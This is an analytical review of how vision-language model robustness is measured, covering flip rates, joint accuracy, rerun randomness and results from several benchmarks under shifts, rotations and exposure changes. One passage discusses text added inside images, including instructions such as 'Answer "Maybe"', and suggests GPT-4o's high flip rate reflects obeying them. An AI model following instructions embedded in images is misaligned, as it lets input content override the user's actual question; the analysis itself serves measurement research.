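Entropy distinguishes a question whose answer flips once from one whose answer flips often, while the any-flip rate counts both the same. Rosenfeld and colleagues made 27 variants of each image, so each question has 28 answers. One "no" and 27 "yes" answers give an entropy of 0.15 (with natural logarithms), and an even split gives 0.69, the maximum for two answers. But entropy doesn't depend on which image produced the odd answer. It is 0.15 whether the lone "no" came from a variant, in which case one of the 27 base-variant pairs flipped, or from the base image, in which case all 27 did.

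### The any-flip rate grows with the number of variants

An extra variant can flip a question that had been stable, but it can't make a flipped question stable again. As K grows, the any-flip rate can therefore only rise or stay the same, and joint consistency and joint accuracy can only fall or stay the same. The mean flip rate has no such built-in trend. It rises only if the new variant flips more answers than the average variant does. If F̄ is the mean flip rate, the any-flip rate V lies within

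F̄ ≤ V ≤ min(1, K × F̄).

V is at the lower limit when every variant flips the same questions, and at the upper limit when no question flips twice.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench cover most of this range. Shrinking the image is a single variant, so the mean flip rate and the any-flip rate are the same, 8 per cent. Shrinking it and filling the border with black or white makes two variants, with rates of 8 and 9 per cent, so the two border colours flipped almost the same questions. The rates were 6 and 17 per cent for horizontal shifts, and 7 and 36 per cent for all 27 variants together.

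If each of the 27 variants independently flipped the answer to each question with probability 0.07, a question would keep the same answer under all of them with probability 0.93²⁷, or about 0.14, so about 86 per cent of questions would flip at least once. Rosenfeld and colleagues observed 36 per cent, so flips cluster on some questions. Differences between the variants can't explain the gap, because unequal flip rates with the same mean would raise the independent prediction above 86 per cent. A mean flip rate of 7 per cent over 27 variants gives about 1.9 flips per question on average, or about five for each question that flipped at all.

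The table shows how the any-flip rate would grow with the number of variants under three assumptions, all with a mean flip rate of 7 per cent. The middle row assumes that 64 per cent of questions never flip and that the rest flip independently on 19.4 per cent of variants. Real questions surely vary more, but this simple assumption reproduces both published figures.

| Assumption | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 27 |
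|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every question equally likely to flip | 7% | 14% | 30% | 52% | 86% |
| Only 36% of questions can flip | 7% | 13% | 24% | 32% | 36% |
| The same 7% of questions always flip | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |

In the middle row, one model scores 24 per cent on a test with five variants and 36 per cent on a test with 27. Any-flip rates from tests with different K are therefore not comparable, and neither are joint consistency or joint accuracy. If a paper publishes the number of flips for each question, readers can bring two tests to a common size. For a question with m flips among K variants, the chance that k variants picked at random include at least one flip is

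1 − C(K − m, k) / C(K, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A question with 5 flips in 27 would count as flipped in 67 per cent of random sets of five. Averaging this over all questions gives the expected any-flip rate for five variants. The correction deals only with the number of variants. Five small shifts and five large rotations remain different tests.

The limits on V can also show how a paper counted its variants. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe two rotations, 30 degrees in each direction. For the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they report a mean flip rate of 14 per cent under rotation and an any-flip rate of 30 per cent. With two variants, the any-flip rate can be at most twice the mean, or 28 per cent, and rounding doesn't account for the difference. Most likely, the average includes the unrotated image as a third setting. The shifts and the padding also have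 a zero setting in the published list, and including all three zero settings would bring the list to 27. If so, the 7B model has a mean flip rate of about 7.9 per cent over the 24 variants that change the image. If flips were independent, the expected any-flip rate would still be 86 per cent, so the evidence for clustering holds.

### Averages over a range of image sizes

Some changes come in a natural order, such as a series of ever larger images. Schild and de Melo summarise such a series with the area under the scaling curve (AUSC). They keep only the questions that the model answered correctly at the original size, and calculate the share Accⱼ that it still answers correctly at each of M levels. The score is

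AUSC = (1 / (M − 1)) × Σ ½(Accⱼ + Accⱼ₊₁),

where the sum runs over neighbouring levels. If a model keeps 95, 90, 80 and 60 per cent of its right answers at four sizes, the averages of neighbours are 92.5, 85 and 70, and AUSC is 82.5 per cent. A score of 1 means that no right answer was lost at any level.

AUSC is an average, so adding levels to a test doesn't lower it unless the added levels are harder. It also doesn't distinguish a model that loses the same answers at every size from one that loses different answers each time. Schild and de Melo caution that their scores are comparable only between models tested on the same questions.

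The companion score for rescued answers is the Prediction Variance Score (PVS), whose published values are too high for a rate at a single size. More attempts can rescue many more answers. In the paper, Llama-3.2-11B got 38.7 per cent of all questions wrong at first but right under at least one change. These questions make up about 77 per cent of its initial errors. A typical single change rescued only about 17 per cent of those errors, and the model's PVS is 48 per cent. The three rates would be consistent if the PVS counts a rescue at any size within one kind of change, and the 77 per cent covers all sizes and kinds.

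Schild and de Melo conclude that only a small fraction of wrong answers come from fundamental limits in reasoning. Their 77 per cent rescue rate is weak support for this, because a rescue rate over K attempts rises with K even for a model that guesses. A model that picks randomly and independently among four options has a 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94 per cent, chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Guessing is harder on questions with free-form answers, which the study also includes, but the rescue rate must still be compared with the rate expected from chance before it can count as evidence of hidden ability.

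### Average and worst-case accuracy in DynaMath

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMATH*, made joint accuracy a headline score for mathematical questions with pictures. They wrote 501 seed questions as short programs. Each program draws random values, works out the correct answer and, in 470 cases, plots a matching picture. The other 31 keep a fixed picture and vary only the text. Ten variants per seed made 5,010 questions. With N seeds and M variants of each, the two scores are

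average-case accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/M) Σⱼ 1[answer to variant j of seed i is right],

worst-case accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ 1[answer to variant j of seed i is right],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The minimum is 1 only if all ten answers are right, so worst-case accuracy is joint accuracy over ten versions. The models are now two years old, but the results still illustrate how the two scores relate.

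| Model | Average-case | Worst-case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.8% | 35.3% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 34.7% | 0.54 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 55.1% | 28.3% | 0.51 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 16.6% | 1.8% | 0.11 |

The variants can change the correct answer, so these scores don't measure whether answers stay the same. The programs vary colours, numbers, shapes, types of function and the layout of graphs, and of these only colour is usually irrelevant to the answer. In one seed question, the model sees a plot of f(x) = |x − a| and must say whether the function is differentiable at x = 0. It is, unless a is 0, which puts the graph's sharp corner at that point. GPT-4o got seven of eight additional shifted graphs wrong because it kept placing the corner at zero, and so gave almost perfectly consistent answers when the correct answer had changed. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to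 give the period of a sine curve as 2π whatever the plot showed.

A large gap between the two scores is partly a matter of arithmetic. If Claude had an independent 64.8 per cent chance of answering each variant correctly, it would get all ten right on only 1.3 per cent of seeds. It did so on 35.3 per cent, so its right answers cluster strongly by seed, as flips do in the tests by Rosenfeld and colleagues. Zou and colleagues use the ratio of the two scores to measure robustness, but if answers were independent, that ratio would equal the average-case accuracy to the ninth power. A weak model therefore tends to have a low ratio even if it is no more erratic than a strong one. Twenty students averaged 77.3 per cent, but they saw only two variants per seed, so there is no comparable human figure.

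Random errors could also lower the worst-case score. Zou and colleagues had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each next word, to 0. At that setting, the model should always pick the most probable word. They then ran 501 questions five times and compared each answer with the first. On average, the answers matched 94.1 per cent of the time for GPT-4o, 92.5 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 98.9 per cent for Qwen2-VL-72B and 99.0 per cent for InternVL2-76B. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence that randomness isn't the main problem.

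The comparison understates how much randomness could affect GPT-4o's worst-case accuracy, because the 5.9 per cent mismatch rate applies to one answer, whereas worst-case accuracy requires right answers on all ten variants. If random changes were equally likely on every question, 46 per cent of seeds would have at least one changed answer among their ten variants. For Qwen2-VL-72B the same calculation gives about 10 per cent, too little to explain its drop in accuracy from 55 to 28 per cent. Better evidence that failures aren't just random comes from seeds that a model solved in some variants but got wrong on every repetition of others, since chance is unlikely to produce the same failure on every run. These made up 21.8 per cent of all seeds for GPT-4o, 18.4 per cent for Gemini, 29.9 per cent for Qwen2-VL-72B and 28.3 per cent for InternVL2-76B.

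### When do two free-form answers count as the same?

All these measures need a rule for deciding whether two answers match. For "yes" and "no" or lettered options the rule is obvious. For open questions it isn't, so *MM-R3* reports four scores:

- Accuracy counts an answer as right if it contains the gold answer as a string.
- Similarity to the gold answer comes from a language model that turns both texts into lists of numbers and compares them. The score is the average over all answers.
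- Consistency accuracy compares the model's answers to different versions of one input, two at a time, and gives the share of pairs whose similarity exceeds 0.7.
- Consistency similarity is the average similarity of those pairs, with no threshold.

String matching can mark a reasonable answer wrong because its wording differs from the gold answer. If the gold answer is "person" and the model writes "baseball player", the accuracy is 0. The similarity score is 54.4 out of 100, which is still below the threshold of 0.7 (70 on the same scale), so if a model wrote "person" for one version and "baseball player" for another, the pair would count as inconsistent. The threshold comes from a standard collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and may not suit one-word answers. Similarity scores can also be too high, since two descriptions of a room may share most of their words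 and disagree on the one detail that matters.

Comparing all answers with each other, rather than with a base answer, also changes what the score measures. When a model answered "copper", "copper" and "yes" to three wordings of a question, its consistency accuracy was 33.3 per cent, because only one of the three pairs matched. If the first answer were the base, the mean flip rate would be 50 per cent and the any-flip rate 100 per cent. One advantage of averaging over pairs is that the score doesn't tend to rise or fall with the number of versions.

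Two other studies show how large the errors from a matching rule can be. On the VQA v2 questions that Duan and colleagues used, 6.4 per cent of changed outputs were still among the accepted human answers. Of the outputs outside that list, 3.2 per cent were also correct, for instance because they were synonyms. Schild and de Melo used a small language model, GPT-5-nano, to mark open answers as right or wrong, and it agreed with people on over 97 per cent of 500 answers. That is a good result for measuring accuracy, but measuring flips means comparing two marks. If 3 per cent of marks were wrong at random, nearly 6 per cent of stable pairs would appear to change between right and wrong. Identical answers should therefore never be marked separately.

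### Changing the image and the wording together

Some errors appear only when the picture and the question both change. Duan and colleagues tested this with four inputs per case: the original, one with only the image changed, one with only the wording changed, and one with both changed. In one case, they shifted the shading of some donuts and rewrote "What color are the donuts?" as "Which color do these donuts have?" The model answered "brown" to the first three inputs and "yellow" to the fourth, so testing each change separately would have missed the error.

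The margin, the gap between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the wrong one, shows how this can happen. Suppose the margin is 1.0 on the original, 0.4 with the new image and 0.3 with the new wording. The model is right all three times. The new image lowered the margin by 0.6 and the new wording lowered it by 0.7, so if the two effects add up, the margin with both changes is 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.3, and the model gets the answer wrong. Duan and colleagues applied this prediction to 84,768 confirmed failures. In 83.5 per cent of them, adding the two separate effects predicted the error. The remaining 16.5 per cent were true interactions, in which the sum predicted a right answer but the model gave a wrong one.

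Duan and colleagues call a failure "joint" when it occurs only if both the image and the text are changed. In "joint consistency" and "joint accuracy", the word means that the score covers a whole set of answers, even if each variant in the set differs from the base image in only one way.

When both inputs changed, the method found an average of 142 such failures per 1,000 calls across six pairings of a model with a task, compared with 56 when only the image changed. It found at least one failure on 98.2 per cent of questions. That figure is an any-flip rate across 1,000 attempts, on questions selected because the model first got them right, so it should not be compared with the 36 per cent that Rosenfeld and colleagues found with 27 variants.

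The four inputs also need careful checking, because two harmless changes can alter the correct answer when they are combined. This happened in 8.3 per cent of the apparent joint failures, and testing each change separately can't reveal it. Duan and colleagues rejected 22.5 per cent of these apparent failures in total, mostly after checking the combined input. The two single-change inputs accounted for only 2.8 percentage points.

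### Identical inputs can give different answers

The visual change may not have caused a flip between a base image and its variant, because the model might give different answers to the same image. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't rule this out for models that run on a company's servers. The server processes many users' requests in batches, and the composition of a batch can affect how the arithmetic rounds. These tiny differences can change which word the model outputs when two are almost equally probable. Models that reason at length before answering have many such points where two runs can diverge.

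Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video*, tested Gemini models on 43 home videos of children at play, 12 of whom had an autism diagnosis. They ran eight configurations built on Gemini 3.1 Pro three times each at temperature 0. Depending on the configuration, the label changed at least once for 16.3 to 37.2 per cent of clips, with a median of 19.8 per cent. The three runs used different random seed settings, so the requests weren't identical. Separately, five identical requests per clip to Gemini 2.5 Pro gave accuracies that differed by up to 7.0 points.

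With 43 clips, those 7 points correspond to three videos, and the range of 16.3 to 37.2 per cent corresponds to 7 to 16 videos. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the lowest rate is about 8 to 30 per cent. The task is also unusually hard, since the model must assign one of two labels to several minutes of video, often in borderline cases. These rates shouldn't be used as estimates for ordinary questions about photographs.

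Accuracy can stay exactly the same when a model's answers change at random, just as it can when visual changes flip them. Li and colleagues' full method labelled 37 of the 43 clips correctly (86.0 per cent) in each of its three runs, but only 32 clips were labelled correctly in all three. The other five correct answers in each run were on clips that the method got wrong in at least one other run.

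Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, found far less randomness in a larger test without images. They ran 150 tasks ten times each at temperature 0 on two Llama models and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each task required the model to call a software function with the right arguments. Depending on the model, only one, three or four tasks (0.7, 2.0 or 2.7 per cent) ever changed between right and wrong. Short, tightly specified outputs probably leave less room for two runs to differ than a judgement about a video does. VLMs may also be fairly stable on simpler visual tasks. When Duan and colleagues repeated questions to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers varied on 2.3 to 4.7 per cent of them. Each task had only 38 to 45 questions, however, so those percentages represent one or two questions per task.

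These rates rise with the number of runs, just as the any-flip rate rises with the number of variants. The rerun flip rate, the share of questions whose answer changes when the identical input runs once more, is lower because it compares only two runs. In the video study, the median rate across three runs was 19.8 per cent. With two possible labels, a clip that changes must split two to one, so two of its three pairs of runs disagree. The median therefore corresponds to a rerun flip rate of about 13 per cent.

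### Comparing variants with reruns

The basic way to account for the model's own randomness is to run the base image again with the same settings and form of request as the variants, and in the same period, since a provider may update a model without notice. If 9 per cent of answers differ between the base image and a variant, and 3 per cent differ between two runs of the base image, the visual change accounts for roughly 6 percentage points.

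*MM-R3* includes such a baseline, and it changes the conclusion for the task that hides part of the image behind masks of varying shape and colour. GPT-4V and Qwen-VL-Chat look about equally sensitive to the mask, with consistency accuracies of 34.4 and 30.7 per cent across different masks. But when each model was run four times on the same masked image, GPT-4V scored only 37.2 per cent and Qwen-VL-Chat scored 75.7. GPT-4V was therefore almost as inconsistent when the mask stayed the same, whereas changing the mask made Qwen-VL-Chat much less consistent.

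Subtracting the base image's rerun rate is only approximate, because a visual change can also make a model more or less decided. Suppose a model says "yes" to the base image 60 per cent of the time and to the variant 90 per cent of the time. Two runs of the base image disagree with probability 0.48, but a run of the base image and a run of the variant disagree with probability 0.42. The subtraction gives a negative effect, although the variant clearly changed the model's behaviour. Running the variant twice as well solves this. Write d for the rate of disagreement between two runs, and uₐ and vₐ for the probabilities of answer a on the base image and the variant. Then

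d(base, variant) − ½[d(base, base) + d(variant, variant)] = ½ Σ (uₐ − vₐ)².

The right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only if the model gives each answer with the same probability for both images. In the example, two runs on the variant disagree with probability 0.18, so the right-hand side is 0.42 − ½(0.48 + 0.18) = 0.09.

Both sides of a comparison must also be on the same scale. Chen and colleagues report that harmless changes to a prompt, such as an added instruction to use the tools provided, produced a spread 11 to 58 times larger than reruns did. But they measured the spread for reruns on a score averaged over 150 tasks, and the spread for prompt changes on differences in single tasks, which is naturally much larger. Their published correlations and spreads can be used to convert both figures into the share of outcomes that change.

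| Model | Between two reruns | Between two prompt versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

On this scale, changing the prompt has a large effect on the smallest model, a moderate effect on Gemini, and no more effect than a rerun on the 70B model. The baseline for an any-flip rate is the any-flip rate over the same number of reruns. A result for 27 variants therefore needs 27 reruns of the base image, or both can be reduced to the same smaller number.

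Researchers who run an open model on their own machines can often avoid randomness in its answers by turning off random sampling. Rosenfeld and colleagues did this, so any flips in their open models' answers should be effects of the image. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which run on company servers, where the same setting doesn't guarantee identical answers. For such models, Duan and colleagues ran each input five more times and counted a failure only if at least three of the five answers were wrong. This majority vote removes most accidental failures, but it measures the model's usual answer, and someone who asks once may get a different one.

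The software that produces the variants can also cause flips. When Duan and colleagues passed the original images through their redrawing network without any intended edit, 4 to 9 per cent of outputs changed, even though the correct answer stayed the same.

Clustering also affects how precisely a test measures these rates. A test with 1,000 questions and 27 variants yields 27,000 pairs, but if most flips come from the same few hundred questions, the pairs carry much less information than 27,000 separate questions would. Confidence intervals that treat every pair as independent will be too narrow. Duan and colleagues therefore resample whole source images, keeping each image's variants together, and recalculate the score each time.

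## How often do answers change when an image is shifted, rotated or re-exposed?

A photograph taken with slightly more or less light shows the same scene, and for most questions it supports the same answer. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) brightened or darkened the images in physics questions from M3CoT, a set of picture questions that take several steps of reasoning. They changed the exposure by 0.45 to 0.65 exposure values. One exposure value doubles or halves the light, so the images had the equivalent of 37 to 57 per cent more light or 27 to 36 per cent less.

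| Model | Accuracy on base images | Published flip rate | Possible mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% | 0.6–9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% | 1.4–21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% | 3.2–47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% | 4.2–62.4% |

The published rate is almost certainly an any-flip rate rather than the share of answers that one exposure change alters. Each base image had 15 variants with randomly drawn exposures, and a question counts as flipped if at least one variant gets a different answer. Jung and colleagues mention 41 flips for GPT-5.5, which at a rate of 9.6 per cent implies a total of about 427. That fits the number of images (their other M3CoT tests used 429 and 449), not the roughly 6,400 base-variant pairs. The last column applies the limits from the previous section, by which the mean flip rate lies between a fifteenth of the any-flip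 rate and the any-flip rate itself. For a user who sends GPT-5.5 one slightly darker photograph, the risk of a changed answer could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9.6 per cent.

The two open models, Qwen and Gemma, ran on the researchers' own machines without random sampling. When Jung and colleagues repeated one complete setting, all 1,040 outputs were identical, so these models' flips come from the images. The researchers report no reruns of the base images for GPT-5.5 and Claude, and they used deterministic settings only where a model offered them. If each variant had an independent 0.7 per cent chance of a different answer for reasons unrelated to exposure, that would be enough to produce GPT-5.5's figure of 9.6 per cent of questions flipping at least once in 15 tries. A 1.6 per cent chance would produce Claude's 21.7 per cent. Random changes tend to cluster on a few borderline questions,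 which makes them less likely to explain the whole rate, but long chains of reasoning give two runs more opportunities to diverge. Without reruns, the figures for the closed models are best read as upper limits on the effect of exposure.

Of the 41 questions on which GPT-5.5 flipped, Qwen3-VL-8B also flipped on 31, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The odds that Claude flipped were 5.2 times as high on questions where Qwen flipped as on those where it didn't. The same questions evidently cause trouble for several models, but this overlap doesn't show whether exposure caused the flips, because models would also change their answers to difficult questions at random.

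Many of the flips turned right answers into wrong ones. Claude was wrong on 8.2 per cent of the base images. Even if its answers to all of those questions flipped, its answers to another 13.5 per cent of all questions must have changed from right to wrong at least once. It therefore answered at most 78.3 per cent of questions correctly on the base image and all 15 variants, compared with 91.8 per cent on the base images alone. For GPT-5.5 the maximum is 90.4 per cent. These calculations assume that the published accuracy and flip rates cover the same questions. When an input flipped an open model's answer, the new answer was right only about 30 per cent of the time.

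### The questions can matter more than the change

Jung and colleagues also tested the two open models on robot scenes from Robo2VLM and medical images from GMAI-MMBench. They generated altered copies of each image until they had one that flipped the answer and one that didn't, stopping after 15 copies if none had flipped it. Each rate is again the share of questions with at least one flip. The M3CoT exposure figures differ slightly from those above because the images were different.

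| Questions | Change | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3CoT | Exposure | 42.7% | 61.9% |
| M3CoT | White balance | 44.3% | 60.6% |
| M3CoT | Two rounds of JPEG compression | 43.6% | 66.4% |
| Robo2VLM | Exposure | 19.1% | 26.3% |
| Robo2VLM | Smudged lens | 15.4% | 27.0% |
| Robo2VLM | Motion blur | 16.8% | 33.0% |
| GMAI-MMBench | Contrast and brightness curve | 58.3% | 51.0% |
| GMAI-MMBench | Defocus | 44.3% | 38.5% |
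| GMAI-MMBench | Rotation by 1.5 to 4 degrees | 57.3% | 63.0% |

The same range of exposure changes flipped more than twice as many questions on M3CoT as on Robo2VLM. Within each set, Qwen's flip rate differed by less than 4 points from one change to another. A flip rate for "exposure" therefore depends on the model, the change and the questions. The high medical rates are also partly due to selection, because Jung and colleagues had removed every medical question that was answered correctly in a single query without the image. Questions that a model can answer from the text alone are likely to be stable, so removing them raises the measured flip rate.

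Gemma-3-12B changed its answer to a question about a robot arm when the image was darkened, although brightness has little to do with the answer. The question was which phase of the action comes next when the arm has released a can and is moving away with an open gripper. On the base image, the model correctly chose "Approaching the can with open gripper". On the darker copy, it chose the phase that the question describes as already under way.

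### Shifts of a few pixels

Rosenfeld and colleagues report both the mean flip rate and the any-flip rate, which makes their results easier to interpret. The table shows their NaturalBench results as percentages, with the mean flip rate before the slash and the any-flip rate after it.

| Model | Shift | Pad or crop | Rotate | Shrink | Shrink and pad | Add text | All 27 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
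| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6 / 17 | 7 / 17 | 8 / 17 | 8 / 8 | 8 / 9 | 9 / 25 | 7 / 36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8 / 24 | 8 / 21 | 14 / 30 | 9 / 9 | 9 / 12 | 10 / 28 | 9 / 52 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4 / 11 | 4 / 11 | 7 / 14 | 2 / 2 | 5 / 6 | 4 / 9 | 4 / 23 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5 / 14 | 5 / 13 | 16 / 27 | 2 / 2 | 6 / 8 | 5 / 13 | 7 / 36 |
| InternVL | 5 / 14 | 5 / 14 | 12 / 21 | 2 / 2 | 6 / 8 | 5 / 12 | 6 / 32 |
| GPT-4o | 8 / 19 | 8 / 18 | 8 / 15 | 8 / 8 | 8 / 11 | 34 / 92 | 14 / 93 |
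| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 / 17 | 7 / 17 | 8 / 16 | 6 / 6 | 8 / 10 | 12 / 41 | 8 / 49 |

GPT-4o's any-flip rate of 93 per cent comes mainly from added text. Horizontal shifts alone flipped its answers to 19 per cent of the questions, about the same share as for Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Rosenfeld and colleagues don't give a combined rate without the text, but it must lie between 19 per cent, the highest rate among the other five kinds of change, and 71 per cent, the sum of those five rates.

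The wording of the added texts may explain why so many of GPT-4o's answers changed. Two of the six, 'You must answer "I dont know"' and 'Answer "Maybe"', are instructions to give a reply that is not an option in NaturalBench questions. A model that obeyed only those two would have a mean flip rate of 33 per cent and an any-flip rate of 100 per cent, close to the 34 and 92 per cent in the table. If so, the result measures how readily GPT-4o followed instructions in the picture.

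GPT-4o's mean flip rate was 8 per cent for each of the five kinds of change without text, from a shift of a few pixels to a rotation by 30 degrees. The open models' flip rates varied considerably with the kind of change. A uniform rate would be expected if some of the flips came from the model's own randomness, which altered 5.9 per cent of GPT-4o's answers in the DynaMath reruns. The DynaMath questions were harder, so that figure doesn't carry over directly, but 8 points probably overstates the effect of the image changes. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the closed models on only 560 images, and both models date from 2024, so their rates are weak evidence about current systems.

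LLaVA-1.5-7B, the oldest open model, appears the most stable, partly because it resizes every image to 336 by 336 pixels, which can make changes to the original smaller. If the original is 1,024 pixels wide, a 4-pixel shift becomes about 1.3 pixels. Shrinking the image to nine tenths of its size changes even less, because the model resizes both versions to the same dimensions. Its 2 per cent flip rate on shrunken images may mean that it received two nearly identical inputs.

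Stability also varies with the type of question. On SEEDBench, a multiple-choice test of scene understanding, at least one shift changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer to 31 per cent of both counting questions and questions about writing, but to only 14 per cent of questions about the scene as a whole. This pattern is plausible because counting and reading depend on small details. Rotation changed the answers to 26 per cent of questions about documents (DocVQA) and 23 per cent of questions about writing in photographs (TextVQA), compared with 14 per cent on SEEDBench. However, DocVQA and TextVQA answers are free-form, and Rosenfeld and colleagues removed only differences in capitals, spaces and final full stops, so some of these changes may be only in wording.

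### Accuracy hardly moves

Wani and colleagues applied nearly the same changes to SEEDBench and also counted the harmful and helpful flips. Their main model was Qwen3-VL-2B, which answered 61.7 per cent of the original questions correctly. The table gives the flip counts for one set of 3,500 images and the resulting accuracy differences. The answer flip rates are averages over four such sets.

| Change | Pairs | Harmful flips | Helpful flips | Accuracy difference | Answer flip rate |
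|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 27,944 | 694 | 618 | −0.3 points | 6.2% |
| Pad or crop | 27,944 | 725 | 642 | −0.3 points | 6.5% |
| Shrink | 3,493 | 95 | 106 | +0.3 points | 7.9% |
| Shrink and pad | 6,986 | 232 | 181 | −0.7 points | 8.0% |
| Rotate by 30 degrees | 6,986 | 390 | 262 | −1.8 points | 12.2% |

Shifting the image changed one answer in sixteen but lowered accuracy by only about a quarter of a point. This is the cancellation described earlier, here with image content unchanged. The 694 harmful and 618 helpful flips make up 4.7 per cent of the pairs, so about 1.5 per cent must have changed from one wrong answer to another. Shrinking the image changed almost 8 per cent of the answers and raised accuracy slightly. Rotation, unlike the other changes, caused clearly more harmful flips than helpful ones. Some of the harmful flips could be correct responses to a changed direction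 in the image, since Wani and colleagues didn't separate questions that depend on orientation.

At least one variant flipped the answer on 37.6 per cent of the images. It is not entirely clear how many variants this figure covers. The counts of harmful and helpful flips cover 24 variants per image, including three with a misleading instruction. But Wani and colleagues give a mean flip rate of 7.9 per cent for all variants, which fits the individual rates only if the boxes with random characters and the empty boxes are also counted, making 30 variants. With 24, the mean would be about 8.6 per cent.

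In a smaller check, the same model answered questions about 100 photographs from GQA, another question set. Changes of brightness and contrast flipped at most 1.8 per cent of answers, blur flipped 8.0 per cent and JPEG compression 7.4 per cent. The brightness and contrast rate is far below the 40 to 60 per cent that Jung and colleagues found for exposure, but their larger number of attempts could account for much of the gap. If 15 independent changes each flipped 1.8 per cent of answers, 24 per cent of questions would flip at least once. The longer reasoning that M3CoT demands could account for more of the gap. One hundred images are too few to determine how much each factor contributes.

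### Does a change that looks worse do more damage?

Saxena and colleagues tested a much wider range of changes on MMBench and MMMU-Pro. They used 42 changes at three strengths each and seven that are either on or off, for a total of 133 settings. The main comparison covers nine models that answered without writing out their reasoning.

Most mild changes had little effect on accuracy. Depending on the model, 64 to 90 per cent of the low-strength settings lowered accuracy on MMBench by at most one point. The average loss over all 133 settings was 1.7 to 3.5 points, but the strongest upsampling setting lowered every model's accuracy by 26 to 34 points. An average over many settings can therefore hide a failure that would be serious for anyone whose software applies that operation.

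Saxena and colleagues conclude that how severe a change looks is a poor predictor of how difficult it is for models. Their main example is low-strength glass blur, which moves pixels around locally to imitate the view through frosted glass. It lowered MMBench accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while a strong reduction in brightness lowered it by 1.6. Strong JPEG compression lowered accuracy by less than one point for the Qwen and InternVL models. Changes that rearrange pixels thus lowered accuracy more than changes that darken or compress the whole picture, even when the darkened or compressed picture looked worse.

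That conclusion holds across different kinds of change, but within a single kind, greater strength usually made the task harder. Of the 378 combinations of a model and a graded change on MMBench, 80 per cent lost at most one point at low strength, 48 per cent at medium strength and 25 per cent at high strength. The number of combinations that lost more than ten points rose from 2 to 9 to 38. Glass blur was an exception, as the Qwen models lost 7.0 points at low strength, 5.6 at medium and 4.1 at high. This may reflect the settings as much as the models, because the labels "low" and "high" rest on how the designers ordered the images by eye. There is also no common unit for comparing the strength of different kinds of change, such as glass blur and darkness.

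Flipping the picture vertically lowered accuracy on MMBench by 10.3 points, more than 39 of the 42 graded changes did at their highest strength. Mirroring it left to right lowered accuracy by 6.9 points. Saxena and colleagues call the vertical flip a trivial change, but they kept the original gold answers, which can be wrong for questions about position once the picture is flipped. Upside-down writing is also harder for people to read. The 10.3-point drop therefore includes both real errors and answers that were correct for the flipped picture but marked wrong, and only a filter for orientation, like the one Rosenfeld and colleagues used, could separate them.

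As with histogram equalisation, these accuracy losses don't show how many answers changed, so Saxena and colleagues also counted harmful flips. On MMBench, changes in geometry and resolution caused more harmful flips than changes in colour and brightness.

The figures above come from a March 2026 version of the study by Saxena and colleagues, which covers 11 models, including two that reason at length before answering. The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, covers 15 models from five families, including GPT-5.4-mini. It reports the same main results, with a loss of about 8 points for mild glass blur and up to 34 points for the most harmful changes.

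All these operations act on the whole picture. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced V2R-Bench, which varies the position, scale, orientation and context of objects. These changes are closer to what happens when a camera or an object moves, but they alter the image more than a cyclic shift does. A smaller object occupies fewer pixels, and one in unfamiliar surroundings loses cues that help identify it, so an error on V2R-Bench can come from weaker visual evidence.

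### Which results can be compared?

The studies' methods match most closely on SEEDBench, where Rosenfeld et al. and Wani et al. both used cyclic shifts of 4, 8, 12 and 16 pixels in each direction.

| Model | Study | Mean flip rate | Any-flip rate over eight shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Wani and colleagues | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 8% | 21% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Wani and colleagues | 9.7% | 22.9% |
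| Gemma-3-12B | Wani and colleagues | 14.5% | 35.5% |

Rosenfeld and colleagues let the model write its answer, while Wani and colleagues took the option whose text the model assigned the highest probability. The two methods can select different answers, so small differences between studies mean little. With both methods, though, a shift too small for most people to notice changes several per cent of answers, and eight such shifts together change the answers to between a sixth and a third of the questions.

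The exposure results are left out of this table because they use 15 variants instead of eight, harder questions, and answers that follow written reasoning. The gap between GPT-5.5's 9.6 per cent in those results and GPT-4o's 19 per cent under shifts doesn't show that newer models have become twice as stable, because the model, the questions, the kind of change and the number of attempts all differ. A fair test would run both models on the same variants and rerun the base images.

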